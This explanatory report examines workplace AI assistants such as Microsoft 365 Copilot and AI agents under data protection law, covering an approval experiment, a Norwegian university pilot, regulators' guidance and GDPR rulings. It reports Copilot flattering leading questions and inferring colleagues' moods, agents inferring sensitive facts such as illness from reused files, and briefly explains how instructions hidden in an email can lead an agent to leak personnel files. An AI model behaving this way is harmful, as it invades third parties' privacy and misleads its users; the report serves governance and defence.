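Regulators often recommend that a person approve what an AI system does. This assumes that the person will notice a disclosure they would object to. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, tested this assumption with 300 Americans. Each participant received one of six tasks, such as answering their mother's question about work, and wrote a reply using invented emails, notes or calendar entries. They then saw an agent's reply and said whether they preferred their own,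 preferred the agent's, or thought both were good. The researchers mentioned privacy only after this, when they pointed out the sensitive passages, explained whose privacy was at stake, and asked how harmful each disclosure would be.

Leakage was measured by each participant's own judgement. If someone rated four items as harmful to disclose and their draft contained one of them, their leakage rate was 25%. Participants' own drafts averaged 15.7%. The replies they favoured averaged 38.4% if "both are good" counts as choosing one's own draft, and 55.0% if it counts as accepting the agent's. The higher figure is probably closer to what happens in offices, where the agent's draft is already on the screen and someone with no objection will send it. Forty-eight percent of participants preferred the agent's reply or liked both equally.

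Zhang and colleagues sorted nearly all the participants into six groups:

| Share of participants | Reply favoured | Saw harm once told what to look for | Main reason for the choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28% | Own | Yes | Privacy |
| 13% | Own | Yes | Personal voice |
| 7% | Own | No | Personal voice |
| 21% | Agent's, or both | Yes | Usefulness |
| 19% | Agent's, or both | No | Usefulness |
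| 10% | Varied | Yes, but had disclosed the same items themselves | Rarely privacy |

Only the first group supervised the agent as intended. The next two avoided its disclosures because they disliked its style, and might have accepted them if the agent had written better. In the fourth group, 56% praised the agent's reply for its extra detail, even though this included things they later rated as harmful.

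The experiment probably overstates how often approval fails in ordinary use. The researchers chose cases in which the agent's reply contained every sensitive item, and participants compared whole replies, whereas a real user could delete a sentence. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also old. But the participants' task was easier in other ways, because they had only one short message to check and had already thought about what to include when writing their own answer.

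Before they knew what the study was about, 64% of participants said they would rather review an agent's message than have it sent automatically, though few mentioned privacy as a worry. Their wish for control was reasonable, but this evidence suggests that a confirmation button alone does little to protect privacy. The share of participants who raised privacy concerns rose from 15% to 37% after the researchers showed them the sensitive passages and explained the context. An approval screen that names the recipient and highlights personal details might therefore work better, but the software would first have to find those details, and the experiment didn't test whether people would then choose differently.

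Approval protects privacy even less when the information is about someone else. Participants tended to rate disclosures about other people as less harmful than disclosures about themselves. One participant, playing a therapist, wrote a public Facebook post that named a patient and exaggerated how long the patient had been sober. A manager who approves a staffing list is also deciding about other people's privacy, and needing to staff a project gives the manager a reason to approve.

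## Observations of AI assistants in real workplaces

Participants in that approval experiment worked from a few invented emails and notes, whereas an employee who switches on an AI assistant at work connects it to years of real ones, including messages from people who don't know the assistant exists. The best-documented such product is Microsoft 365 Copilot, launched in November 2023 and built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs.

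In 2024, Copilot searched the user's files and messages in a fixed sequence. It did not plan a series of searches as an agent does, so observations from that year probably understate what an agent would find.

### A pilot at a Norwegian university

*Pilotere Copilot for Microsoft 365* (Skipenes, Blichfeldt and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of Copilot at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in spring 2024. The test was part of a "regulatory sandbox", a scheme in which Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, helps organisations work out how the law applies to new technology. Five administrators in the IT department first looked for security problems, especially files that staff had shared too widely, and closed off several areas that Copilot should not reach. NTNU then raised the number of testers to ten and later to fifteen. The testers tried Copilot on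 background research for policy papers, meeting summaries and casework by email.

Before the first tests, the university's data protection officer told the testers, who were IT administrators, to go through everything they could open and remove whatever Copilot should not see, particularly other people's personal data. The testers replied that they had too many emails and chat messages to do this, tens of thousands in all. The project leader accepted the risk, reasoning that the messages were very probably about work and that none of these testers had ever handled personnel matters. An employer can hardly expect other staff to clear their mailboxes before a trial when IT administrators could not.

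Skipenes and colleagues report that some Copilot functions used personal data for purposes other than the one it was collected for. One cause is that staff save documents outside the specialist system they belong to, or share them on a collaboration site without classifying them, and Copilot can then use them in another setting. The university's impact assessment also lists old files that nobody had deleted.

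Two examples involving Copilot at a university show how broad access to documents can go wrong. Someone who applies for two jobs at the university is one person under data protection law, but administrative law requires the university to treat the applications as separate cases. A committee's opinion in one case must not influence the other, but Copilot could draw on both. Emails from members of the public also become part of the material Copilot searches, and the senders have no realistic chance of reading a privacy notice first.

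Neither example describes something Copilot did during the pilot. The university didn't publish separate test results because it expected the product to change too fast for them to stay accurate. Of the 376 kinds of casework it had identified, it picked its test tasks from 15 that involve only open information. The pilot is therefore good evidence that reuse happens, but we can learn little from it about how often reuse exposes anything sensitive.

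### Asking about a colleague's mood

The project team disagreed with the claim, which it heard repeatedly, that Copilot created no new risk because it reads only what the user can already read. In theory, a user could search through every email and chat message exchanged with a colleague to judge the colleague's mood, but this might take many hours, while Copilot could do it in seconds. When a user asked about a named person's state of mind, Copilot analysed their messages and gave an assessment.

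The assessment might be wrong, and the colleague being assessed had no way of finding out that anyone had asked for it. Skipenes and colleagues saw that Copilot tended to agree with whoever was asking, for instance when a question suggested that a colleague seemed a bit grumpy that day. They also thought it was likely to invent feelings when it had little information.

The team recommends cutting off Copilot's access to places staff regard as informal or private, such as chat and email. It also suggests considering whether managers with responsibility for personnel should have Copilot at all, which it expects to be more controversial. Both measures take a decision away from the individual user. The team assumed that if a tool makes something possible, somebody will do it, and called it "utopian" to rely on instructing more than 70,000 users.

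### Each prompt sets a purpose

Datatilsynet, the regulator, published its own report, *Copilot med personvernbriller på*, in November 2024. It supports NTNU's findings but not the university's data protection impact assessment (DPIA). NTNU had assessed Copilot as a whole, found it hard to state a clear purpose for it, and settled on legitimate interests as the legal basis. Datatilsynet replied that running Copilot is not a purpose, because Copilot is only a means of carrying out many different tasks. An assessment that ignores those tasks does not satisfy Article 35 of the GDPR. "Helping the user carry out their tasks" is also too vague a purpose, though an employer can fix this by stating which task and why.

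An AI assistant can process personal data even when the task doesn't need any. In one of Datatilsynet's examples, an employee uses Copilot to gather material for a policy paper. The task might otherwise involve no personal data, but Copilot looks through related emails, chats and calendar entries to improve its answer. The employer has then started a new kind of processing that needs its own purpose and legal basis.

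Datatilsynet observes that, in practice, the individual user decides the purpose in each prompt, and so also decides which data Copilot uses. The employer has to apply the compatibility test to each processing activity, not just once for the whole product. Datatilsynet admits it doesn't know how an employer should ensure this. It suggests introducing Copilot for a few roles at a time, training users to narrow the search in their prompts, and encrypting files that Copilot should not use.

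Limiting the roles seems the most useful of these, because an admissions officer has few purposes and someone can assess them beforehand. Training users to write narrow prompts depends on their skill and honesty, and doesn't stop a manager who wants the broad answer. Datatilsynet also advises that Copilot is generally unsuitable for tasks centred on people or their data. That would rule out the staffing request, whichever files Copilot might have opened.

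Email was the hardest part to control. Administrators could stop Copilot from using Teams chats, but according to Datatilsynet they could not switch off its access to a user's mailbox, so employers could not fully follow NTNU's advice. The regulator urged Microsoft to add such a setting. Administrators can now write data loss prevention rules meant to keep specified material away from Copilot. But Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP for Copilot Customizes Data Access Messages* describes a test in which a rule intended to block external email didn't work. This was one practitioner's test, and the cause could have been a mistake in the settings.

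### Old access errors become more serious

Datatilsynet also describes a case at the University of Oslo, where every employee had access to job applicants' CVs and the hiring committee's assessments. The university reported the error and argued that harm was less likely because staff would have had to search for the documents or come across them by chance.

Datatilsynet accepts that the argument from practical obscurity, that information is safer when it is hard to find, usually carries some weight. It says this changes when an organisation uses Copilot, because the software easily retrieves information from obscure places the user may not have known about. Switching on an assistant therefore makes an employer's past mistakes with permissions more serious, even if nobody touches the files. Datatilsynet says such mistakes are very common.

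*Notitie DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), from the Dutch municipalities' information security service (IBD), similarly warns that Copilot can reach poorly restricted SharePoint documents even when the user lacks the necessary access. This probably refers to users who can technically open a document but have no business reason to, although the literal wording implies that Copilot ignores permissions.

### Checking prompts means monitoring staff

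Because instructions and training cannot give an employer full control, Datatilsynet says the employer must also check afterwards how people used Copilot. The employer can do so because Copilot stores each prompt and answer, with references to the source material, in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, and certain administrators can search it.

An AI assistant's log of prompts reveals a great deal about an employee's working day. Norwegian rules forbid employers to monitor employees' use of electronic equipment, except to administer the computer network or to detect or investigate security breaches. Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, thinks the log probably counts as monitoring, even if the employer never intended it to. Keeping the log to check the quality of the service may fall under the exception for network administration. It is much less clear that either exception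 would let an employer read a manager's prompts to see whether the manager had a proper purpose. Datatilsynet says such checks need their own legal basis, which the GDPR may help to provide.

Both the manager who searches an employee's files and the employee have a claim to privacy, and a log that protects the employee intrudes on the manager. The university's current rules, on NTNU's page *Copilot*, favour the person searching. Only IT operations and security staff can open chat logs, and they must first activate three roles in turn. They may do so for security incidents, fault reports, legal orders and users' requests for their own data, but not for control purposes or to support decisions about individuals. These rules apply purpose limitation to the log itself, but they also seem to exclude routine checks of whether staff use Copilot for proper purposes.

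### NTNU's restriction in 2026

After the pilot, NTNU decided to try Microsoft 365 Copilot in small steps with selected roles rather than introduce it across the university. It does offer staff and students Copilot Chat, a different assistant that it assessed separately.

From 19 March 2026, NTNU made Copilot Chat unavailable to employees in Outlook, in the mobile app and on the web. The university said Microsoft was expanding what the assistant could do in Outlook, and that it needed time to assess privacy and security first. It did not attribute the restriction to a leak. Employees could still use Copilot Chat in Teams, and students kept their access. The restriction was still in place in late May.

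The episode bears out a complaint from the 2024 pilot that Microsoft switches on many new functions automatically. Administrators have to find and disable the ones they don't want, which can mean reading dozens of pages of announcements a week. Even an employer's careful assessment of an assistant's purposes may therefore soon be out of date. Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), the Danish state's assessment of Copilot, gives an idea of the work involved. It runs to 245 pages, and an updated second version appeared less than three months after the first.

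### The Dutch assessment

The most influential assessment of Copilot comes from two Dutch bodies that negotiate with software suppliers: SLM, which acts for the government, and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes. SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) presented the government's results on 18 December 2024, and SURF published its own the same day. SURF, which had worked with the consultancy Privacy Company, advised schools and universities not to use Copilot for now, according to VO Council's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024).

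The assessors rated four risks as high, including that Copilot's answers could contain inaccurate or incomplete personal data and that Microsoft kept data about people's use of Copilot for too long. SURF also objected that nobody could tell what personal data Microsoft collected about that use. Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025) quotes SURF's description of Microsoft's information as "incomplete and incomprehensible". It also quotes a Microsoft blog post saying that Copilot would sometimes be "usefully wrong". An error may be useful in a first draft, but it is hard to see how a wrong statement about a named employee would be.

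Microsoft said it had dealt with the objections before a target date of 4 April 2025. PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* reports that SURF announced a more favourable result on 11 September. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) now listed two medium risks and nine low ones. The medium risks were inaccurate personal data in answers and Microsoft's 18-month retention of pseudonymised usage data.

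SURF no longer advised against Copilot, but it told institutions to exercise restraint. The low risk ratings hold only if each institution takes specified measures, such as blocking Copilot's access to the Bing search engine and deciding which tasks staff and students may use it for. Privacy Company added that the medium risks could become high again if Microsoft did too little.

The latest position is Microsoft's, dated 27 May 2026. Kimmijser (2026), the company's public sector lead in the Netherlands, writes in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* that a new assessment by SLM and SURF left both the advice and the two medium risks in place. Kimmijser emphasises that deployment "remains possible", whereas the Dutch advice in 2025 emphasised restraint. Both descriptions fit the same ratings, but Kimmijser's comes from the company that sells Copilot.

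Neither of the remaining risks concerns the use of old files for new purposes, so the Dutch result would not support a university's case for a staffing search. Under the assessment, each institution decides which tasks are acceptable, and the compatibility test applies to that decision.

### The Workplace Harm filter

Copilot includes one limit on how people may use files they are allowed to read. Its "Workplace Harm" filter is meant to stop it from drawing conclusions about employees or evaluating them based on workplace communications. According to Kimmijser, Microsoft developed the filter in dialogue with works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees in many European companies. Microsoft's own German works council at first resisted Copilot. Microsoft says the council was concerned about answers that could be read as evaluating individuals' performance or making impermissible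 inferences about them without supporting data.

The filter is supposed to let a manager's assistant summarise messages the manager can open, but not identify who is losing motivation. It is one of the few restrictions on how information is used, rather than on access to it, in an office product already on sale.

How well the filter works is unclear. Privacy Company found that Microsoft had provided too little information about it and no option to disable or adjust it, and gave this as one reason for not lowering the medium ratings. The filter could also delete accurate statements about someone from a summary, leaving the personal data incomplete. SURF asked institutions to pass on complaints about incorrect filtering as well as about false statements.

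No independent test of the filter appears to have been published. In a good test, the tester would ask the same questions with the filter on and off, including indirect ones such as "Whom should I worry about losing?" An outside tester cannot make that comparison without a way to turn the filter off.

The closest evidence is a small test of a different control, which covers only Teams meetings. *Blocking Microsoft 365 Copilot Making Inferences in Teams Meetings* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2024), an administrator's guide, describes putting some users into a restricted group. Copilot then declined to tell them whether a participant was happy or who had made the most positive contribution, but it still answered the same question from a participant outside the group.

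The setting applies to the person who asks, so to protect one employee, an employer would have to restrict everybody who might attend a meeting with them. The control was off by default, and it also blocked the harmless question of whether a colleague was taking part in the meeting. Its present status is unclear. In a reply to *Blocking Microsoft 365 Copilot Making Inferences in Teams Meetings* (TonyRedmond, 2024), a forum post about the guide, one administrator reported that Microsoft's announcement of the control had disappeared and asked whether the control still existed.

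It is hard to predict whether the Workplace Harm filter would have stopped the staffing decision. It might block any ranking of colleagues, since a ranking is an evaluation. But travel claims and parking requests are forms and may not count as "communications", and a manager could ask who would be available for two years without asking for a judgement on anyone.

### Incidents and counts of exposed files

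Reports of failures in ordinary use provide much less evidence than the pilots and assessments. Jose Lugo's *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot* lists two failures of sensitivity labels, which are markings such as "confidential" that can stop Copilot from using a document. The first is EchoLeak, from June 2025. The second, from January 2026, has the reference number CW1226324 and is probably the fault in which Copilot reportedly summarised emails labelled confidential. Lugo's guide is weak evidence for either case because it is published on a personal website, and the cause of the January fault needs confirmation from Microsoft or an established news outlet.

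If the account is right, it matters for more than security, because a label of this kind sets a rule about use. The person may read the message, but the assistant may not process it. Datatilsynet tells organisations to label any document containing sensitive personal data before Copilot can reach it, and notes that Microsoft also considers this necessary. An employer that relies on labels to keep old personnel files out of a staffing search would have no protection while the labels were failing.

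Some stories of leaks are not true at all. A viral TikTok in 2026 about Copilot leaking layoffs was a joke, as John reported.

Security companies also publish figures on how many files an assistant could expose. Like those in the Syskit survey, these figures describe permissions and don't show which files an assistant retrieved. A site open to all staff may contain confidential files, such as salary reviews, or routine ones, such as canteen menus. A vendor that scans its customers' files can measure permissions more accurately, but those customers may have hired it because they already suspected a problem.

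### Files found and facts inferred

In the case of the Oslo CVs, the committee's opinions were already written down, and anyone who opened the documents could read them. In response to the mood questions at NTNU, by contrast, Copilot produced a statement about a colleague that might not have appeared in any message. The German works council's objection and the Teams test point to the same behaviour, so it is reasonably well established that assistants in real workplaces will make inferences about employees.

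These inferences are less far-reaching than in the staffing example. In the NTNU and Teams cases, a user asked directly about a colleague, and Copilot answered from that person's own words. Grumpiness is not a medical condition, although an assistant that comments on someone's low mood for weeks may come close to describing one. No one reported asking the colleagues whether the answers were correct. No documented workplace case appears to show an assistant inferring an illness, a pregnancy or a similar fact from scattered old files, whether or not anyone asked it to.

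The lack of reported cases is weak evidence of safety. NTNU's first testers had no personnel duties, and its test tasks involved open information, so the pilot was unlikely to produce such a case. In ordinary use, the employee and the manager may both be unaware that there was an inference to report. Copilot's log would hold the prompt, the answer and references to the sources, so it might show that the answer to a staffing request had drawn on travel claims. But somebody would have to check the log, and in Norway the employer would first have to establish that it was allowed to do so.

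## Regulators' guidance on agents and document search

Norway's data protection authority told employers to apply the compatibility test to each use of an assistant, and admitted that it didn't know how they could ensure this. Authorities in Germany, Britain and Spain have since published more practical advice. Most of it concerns what an organisation should decide before an agent starts work, especially which files the agent may open. Few employers know what their files contain, but those that do can follow this advice fairly easily.

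### What force the guidance has

Guidance explains how data protection authorities interpret the GDPR but adds no duties of its own. An employer that ignores a recommendation has not necessarily broken the law, but if an authority investigates, the employer will have to show that it met the underlying rule another way.

The most detailed document is *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (February 2026), a 71-page guide from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD. The AEPD lists measures that organisations could adopt but does not judge any particular use of an agent. It also warns against accumulating measures without evidence that they work, which it calls "security theatre".

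In Germany, the Datenschutzkonferenz published its guidance on RAG in October 2025. It gives the joint view of the country's data protection authorities but leaves each system to be assessed case by case. In the UK, the ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* is part of a January 2026 report on agents. It restates existing law and forecasts how agents may develop, but leaves the regulator's expectations for agents to a later code of practice.

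### Deciding what an agent may open

The AEPD treats an agent as a means of processing personal data, never as a purpose in itself. An organisation should therefore define which services and repositories the agent may reach for each processing activity, and make sure the restriction works. The AEPD bases this on "need to know", a principle from the handling of classified information under which each participant gets only what their part of the work requires. A manager's agent could then open expense claims when it checks expenses but not when it staffs a project. If the agent simply inherited the manager's permissions, it would have the same access for both tasks.

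The AEPD applies the same principle to single steps. An agent that answers email doesn't need the recipient's name when it checks a reply's grammar, and doesn't need to analyse the text when it sends the reply. In another example, an organisation that wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event could ask the organiser about that employee instead of downloading the whole list, which would expose every other guest.

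The ICO is concerned that organisations will set purposes broadly enough to cover everything an agent might do. It says they need a justifiable reason to give an agent access to information, and should not do so just because the information might be useful in the future. This seems to rule out the usual way of installing a general assistant, which is to connect it to the whole document store and see how staff use it.

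The people the ICO consulted disagreed about how strictly to limit an agent's access. Many wanted the organisation or user to choose at the outset what information an agent may use for a specific purpose. Some suggested widening access once the agent had proved that it worked correctly. Others preferred wide access from the start, because an agent performs better with more context. Widening access because an agent works correctly confuses reliability with purpose. For example, a year of scheduling meetings without error gives the employer no reason to let the agent read travel claims.

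The Datenschutzkonferenz says that employees who search for different purposes need different roles, and that the organisation has to ensure they have the right one before they search. The organisation can then separate the data in the index so that each role retrieves only its own part. A manager who approves expenses and plans projects would have two roles and would find the 2021 travel claims in only one of them. Most offices already manage access by role, so this is probably the easiest of the three approaches to adopt. However, the manager can search in the wrong role, and the Datenschutzkonferenz doesn't explain how an employer would prevent that. Database researchers met the same problem when users declared their own purposes.

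Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has since given similar advice to individuals. Its list of ten recommendations, *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, tells users to connect one folder or calendar instead of a whole account, and to let the agent read, but require approval before it changes or deletes anything. It also advises against giving the agent standing permission to act unless users really need to and understand what they are allowing. The AEPD adds that limits typed into an instruction help guide the agent but don't replace permissions and confirmations.

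Hennis (2026), in *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques*, dates these recommendations to 27 October 2026 and argues that an organisation can use them as a list of controls. If a service doesn't let users narrow its access, the AEPD advises them to consider whether the task justifies full access. This recommendation is awkward for employers, who face that choice when they connect SharePoint through Anthropic's connector.

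### Whether building an index is already a new use

Before a RAG system can answer questions, software has to turn every passage into a vector. The Datenschutzkonferenz tells organisations to check whether this step still serves the purpose for which they collected the data or a different one. Its reasons for doubt are that the step prepares the text for a language model and makes search by meaning possible.

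The Datenschutzkonferenz leaves open whether indexing is a new use. If it is, the employer has to apply the compatibility test to the travel claims when it builds the index, even if no agent ever opens them. An index for the accounts team would probably pass, but an index of everything the company holds is much harder to defend, because nobody can name one specific purpose for it. The employer also needs a legal basis for creating and storing the vectors.

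Several of the German recommendations apply at this stage. The organisation chooses which documents go into the index and removes or anonymises personal data it doesn't need. It can apply its usual deletion periods to the index as well as the files, so that a travel claim disappears from both when the tax period ends. It also has to check regularly that the documents are complete and up to date, because old ones lead to false answers. A parking request from 2022 is poor evidence of anyone's health in 2026, so this check could exclude it for accuracy reasons alone.

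The German guidance covers systems that keep vectors in a database and assumes that the organisation runs the whole system itself. It expressly excludes systems that send queries to another service, as many connectors do when they pass an agent's request to the mail or file service's own search. The GDPR still applies to these connectors, but an employer that uses one has to work out for itself how far the guidance applies.

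### Keeping an agent's memory apart

An agent that remembers earlier tasks can carry information from one purpose to another even if its access to files is well controlled. The AEPD describes two extremes in how an organisation can set up this memory. It can put everything in one large memory and let the agent decide what to use, or it can divide the memory by processing activity, by case within each activity, and by user.

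In the staffing example, an employer might let every agent remember the company's holiday calendar, let all staffing tasks share a list of job titles, and restrict notes about a candidate to the project they concern. The agent that plans the next project would then not find a note that someone has "limited availability for health reasons", though the note could still do harm within the original project.

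The AEPD gives the example of a customer service agent that stores past complaints to answer later ones better. If its memory is not divided, a customer who asks the right questions may be able to extract information about earlier customers. The AEPD asks whether such an agent needs to remember past customers' personal data at all. It also suggests setting expiry dates for stored entries and switching off lasting memory for sensitive steps.

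Logs are a second kind of memory, and organisations can easily overlook them. When several activities share one language model, its log may collect prompts about the same person from all of them. Information from expenses, parking and staffing records that the employer had kept separate would then be combined in one file. The AEPD's remedy is for the shared model to log only the source and type of each request, while each activity keeps the content in its own log. This also reduces what an administrator can learn about the staff who wrote the prompts, which was the problem in Norway.

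The organisation decides how far to divide the memory. The AEPD accepts anything from physically separate stores to a single store with labels that the software checks during a search. Labels are cheaper than separate stores, but they protect people only if they are correct.

### The rule of 2

The AEPD also recommends a minimum safeguard that doesn't depend on what is in the files. The "rule of 2" began in 2021 as a security rule for web browsers, and Meta is among those who have adapted it for agents. It concerns three abilities: reading content that nobody has checked, such as incoming email; reaching sensitive information; and acting without asking anyone. An agent should never have all three at once. With any two, the organisation has to restrict or secure the agent in a particular way:

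| Abilities the agent has | What the organisation must do |
| --- | --- |
| Reads unchecked content and reaches sensitive information | Prevent automatic actions without human supervision |
| Reaches sensitive information and acts by itself | Guarantee that the information it reads is intact and secure |
| Reads unchecked content and acts by itself | Keep it away from sensitive information and personal data |

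An outsider can hide instructions in an email. If the agent that reads the email can also open personnel files and send messages, the outsider may get the files. Removing any one of these three abilities prevents this. An assistant that automatically answers all of a user's mail has all three, and the AEPD says organisations should not allow that configuration.

The rule covers more than sending messages. In the AEPD's example, an agent also acts when it changes its long-term memory or copies sensitive information into another repository. An agent that reads outside mail, has access to personnel records and saves its own notes would therefore break the rule even if it never contacted anyone.

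But the staffing agent complies with the rule. It reads sensitive information and gives the manager a list, and the manager decides what to do. The AEPD says the rule is a starting point focused on cybersecurity. Data protection adds requirements, such as complete, consistent and current information when a decision concerns a person. The October advice repeats the rule for individuals in plainer words and says an agent can combine all three abilities if the user confirms any outside action first. But the experiment with drafted replies showed that people often confirm disclosures they would object to if someone pointed them out.

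### When an agent infers something sensitive

The ICO comes closest to describing the staffing decision. It warns that agents may reuse information collected for a different purpose, look for new personal information without the person's knowledge, or use information in ways the person would not reasonably expect. An agent may also infer special category data and use it to make a decision, even when the stated purpose does not involve such data.

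Organisations should assess whether an agent could infer special category data. If it could, they need a lawful basis and an exception under Article 9, and the people concerned must know that this could happen. Alternatively, they can consider technical measures to stop the agent from making or using such inferences.

This advice is correct, but it may not help an employer much. Almost any capable model with access to calendars and expense claims could infer an illness, so the employer's assessment will nearly always find that risk. No Article 9 exception fits the staffing decision, so the employer is left with technical measures. The ICO says it is unclear which measures will let agents do their work while processing data appropriately, and existing tests have not shown a reliable way to stop an agent from inferring something from files it is allowed to read.

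The AEPD treats inferences about new categories of data as a possible breach of data minimisation. It suggests filters between an agent's steps, perhaps using small language models, to detect unnecessary special category data. It also describes how someone can reconstruct confidential information from a series of harmless answers, and recommends checks on how queries relate to each other. These checks, like others that look for unusual behaviour, would probably miss the staffing agent's few ordinary searches.

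Germany's data protection regulators, acting jointly as the Datenschutzkonferenz, describe a risk that the other two treat less directly. A language model already contains personal data from its training, and the organisation usually doesn't know which. When the system passes the model a passage about someone, the model may connect it with what it learned about that person in training. Suppose an employee once wrote publicly about having epilepsy. The model could link that to an unexplained absence in the company's files, though neither source alone would give a manager a reason to worry. The Datenschutzkonferenz says such a link could breach purpose limitation and may not be visible in the answer. It tells organisations to look for effective measures at the design stage but doesn't name one.

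On 12 November 2026, the AEPD's *La Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos aprueba unos Estándares internacionales pioneros* (2026) announced that a network of Ibero-American data protection authorities had unanimously approved standards on AI. The standards specify how organisations should protect data that AI systems infer about people, and include guidelines for agents. The network is a forum, so national authorities would have to put the standards into practice.

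### People who don't know about the agent

An organisation that reuses personal data for a new purpose has to tell the person beforehand. The AEPD confirms that this duty applies when an agent causes the reuse. The employer in the staffing example couldn't have told the employee in time, because it didn't know the agent would choose the travel claims. It could tell all staff that an agent may use any file for any task, but that is the kind of unlimited purpose the ICO warns against.

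Outsiders who have emailed the organisation are even harder to inform, as the Norwegian university recognised. In its October advice, the AEPD reminds users that their mail, calendars and chats contain information about colleagues, clients and patients who never chose to deal with the agent. A user's permission doesn't let them use other people's data however they like. Users should not have the agent gather or deduce sensitive facts about others, or make decisions that affect them, without first considering whether this is appropriate and lawful.

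According to Hennis, the AEPD also tells employees to use only assistants that their organisation has authorised and not to connect work email to a personal AI account. The organisation stays responsible for data about its clients, patients or students. That responsibility belongs with the organisation because an individual employee can hardly judge whether a new task is a compatible use of an old email from a stranger.

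On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that connecting an agent to email or direct messages gives the agent access "on an unprecedented scale" to some of a person's most private data. People who write to the user probably don't know that an agent may read their messages. The commission supervises many of the largest technology companies for the whole EU because their European headquarters are in Ireland.

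Several companies, which the statement doesn't name, had planned to train AI models on data that agents extracted from private messages. After talks with the Data Protection Commission, they committed not to do so. The commission considers such training a breach of the GDPR and says it will take further action where necessary. Several companies also made commitments about special category data, though talks on this continue.

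These commitments cover only training. An agent may still open a private message, put it into a prompt and use it for a task. An email sent to a company in 2021 won't be used to train a future model, but the commitments don't stop the company's agent from reading it in 2026 and drawing conclusions about the sender. The commission says that its statement covers only training and that it will keep examining other problems with agents, with other European authorities.

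The Data Protection Commission may influence those problems by discussing AI products with technology companies. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, published in September 2026, describes the discussions it held between 2021 and 2025, often before the products launched. These discussions are voluntary and separate from formal investigations. They could still help employers, who can't use a control that the manufacturer has left out, such as the mailbox setting Norway's authority wanted from Microsoft. The report has a section on data minimisation but no separate one on purpose limitation.

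### The British code of practice

The ICO's promised code on AI and automated decisions had not appeared by mid-November 2026. On 8 October, the ICO announced that ten AI developers had changed their data practices, and turned its attention to agents. In *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, Stan (2026) quotes Richard Nevinson's warning that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

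The ICO then asked for evidence about agents, due by 20 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the six themes include security, logging and who counts as the controller, and that the answers will feed into the code. A week before the deadline, the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

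Rijo describes the code as statutory. British courts have to take a relevant statutory code into account, so the code would carry more weight than the January report. For now, British employers have a warning about broad purposes but no official guidance on how narrow a general assistant's purpose has to be.

### Advice that depends on an inventory

The Spanish, British and German authorities agree on the main principles. An organisation can't excuse a new use of data by saying the agent chose it, and it should limit the agent's access beforehand instead of trusting it to ignore what it finds. The authorities leave the organisation to decide which reuse is compatible, how finely to divide its files and the agent's memory, and how much usefulness to give up. Those are the hardest decisions in the staffing example.

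Their recommendations also differ in how much an employer has to know about its own files:

| Recommendation | Authority | What the employer must know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apply the rule of 2 | AEPD | What the agent can read and do |
| Give no access without a present reason | ICO | What the task needs |
| Limit repositories by activity | AEPD | What each system is for |
| Delete when retention periods end | Datenschutzkonferenz | The type and date of each document |
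| Separate indexed documents by purpose | Datenschutzkonferenz | Why the organisation has each document |
| Assess possible sensitive inferences | ICO | What the documents reveal together |

The AEPD recognises the problem and recommends a catalogue that records each item's source, owner, age, accuracy, relevance and conditions of use. The catalogue would cover databases as well as emails, minutes, recordings and reports, which the AEPD acknowledges are difficult and expensive to index. For the 2021 travel claims, the catalogue might record that the accounts team needs them for repayment and tax and that nobody else should use them.

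Few organisations have anything like this. The Cabinet Office needed an automated system to deal with its backlog, and fewer than half the organisations in the Syskit survey had even finished reviewing their permissions. The AEPD suggests automated labelling, the only realistic method for millions of files. But software that labelled 99% of 11 million files correctly would still mislabel 110,000.

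Cataloguing also creates privacy risks. The software has to read every dormant file, including those no person has opened for a decade, and this reading also counts as processing. If the software marks the files that reveal someone's health or religion, the catalogue shows where to find the most sensitive material in the organisation. The employer would have to restrict access to the catalogue at least as strictly as access to the files.

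An employer without an inventory could start with an empty index instead. It would connect one source at a time, beginning with those that have an obvious purpose, and leave out dormant files until somebody could explain why a task needed them. This follows the ICO's advice about access and the AEPD's suggestion that organisations introduce agents gradually, starting with lower-risk activities. The agent would be less useful at first. For example, it would miss the 2019 report that showed the employee's experience if nobody had connected the old project archive.

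The travel claims and the parking request would probably never be connected to a staffing agent. But the calendar, the handover notes and the 2024 project plan, which together suggested chemotherapy, would be among the first sources connected to it.

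## European rulings on reused and over-kept data

Fines and judgments, unlike guidance, show what happened to organisations that an authority thought had broken the law. Six European cases deal with keeping old files or using data for new purposes. None involved an AI agent searching an organisation's documents, so this section applies them to agents by analogy. The cases also cover only breaches that came to light, so they are better evidence of what the law requires than of how often organisations break it.

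### A test copy that nobody deleted

In April 2018, a server failed at Digi, one of Hungary's leading internet and television providers. Digi copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into a new database to run tests and correct errors, then forgot about the copy. In September 2019, an ethical hacker told the company that the data of about 322,000 people were open to intruders, and sent one line from the test database as proof. Digi fixed the fault, offered the hacker a reward, deleted the copy and reported the breach. Hungary's data protection authority fined it 100 million forints (about €248,000) for breaking the rules on purpose limitation and storage limitation.

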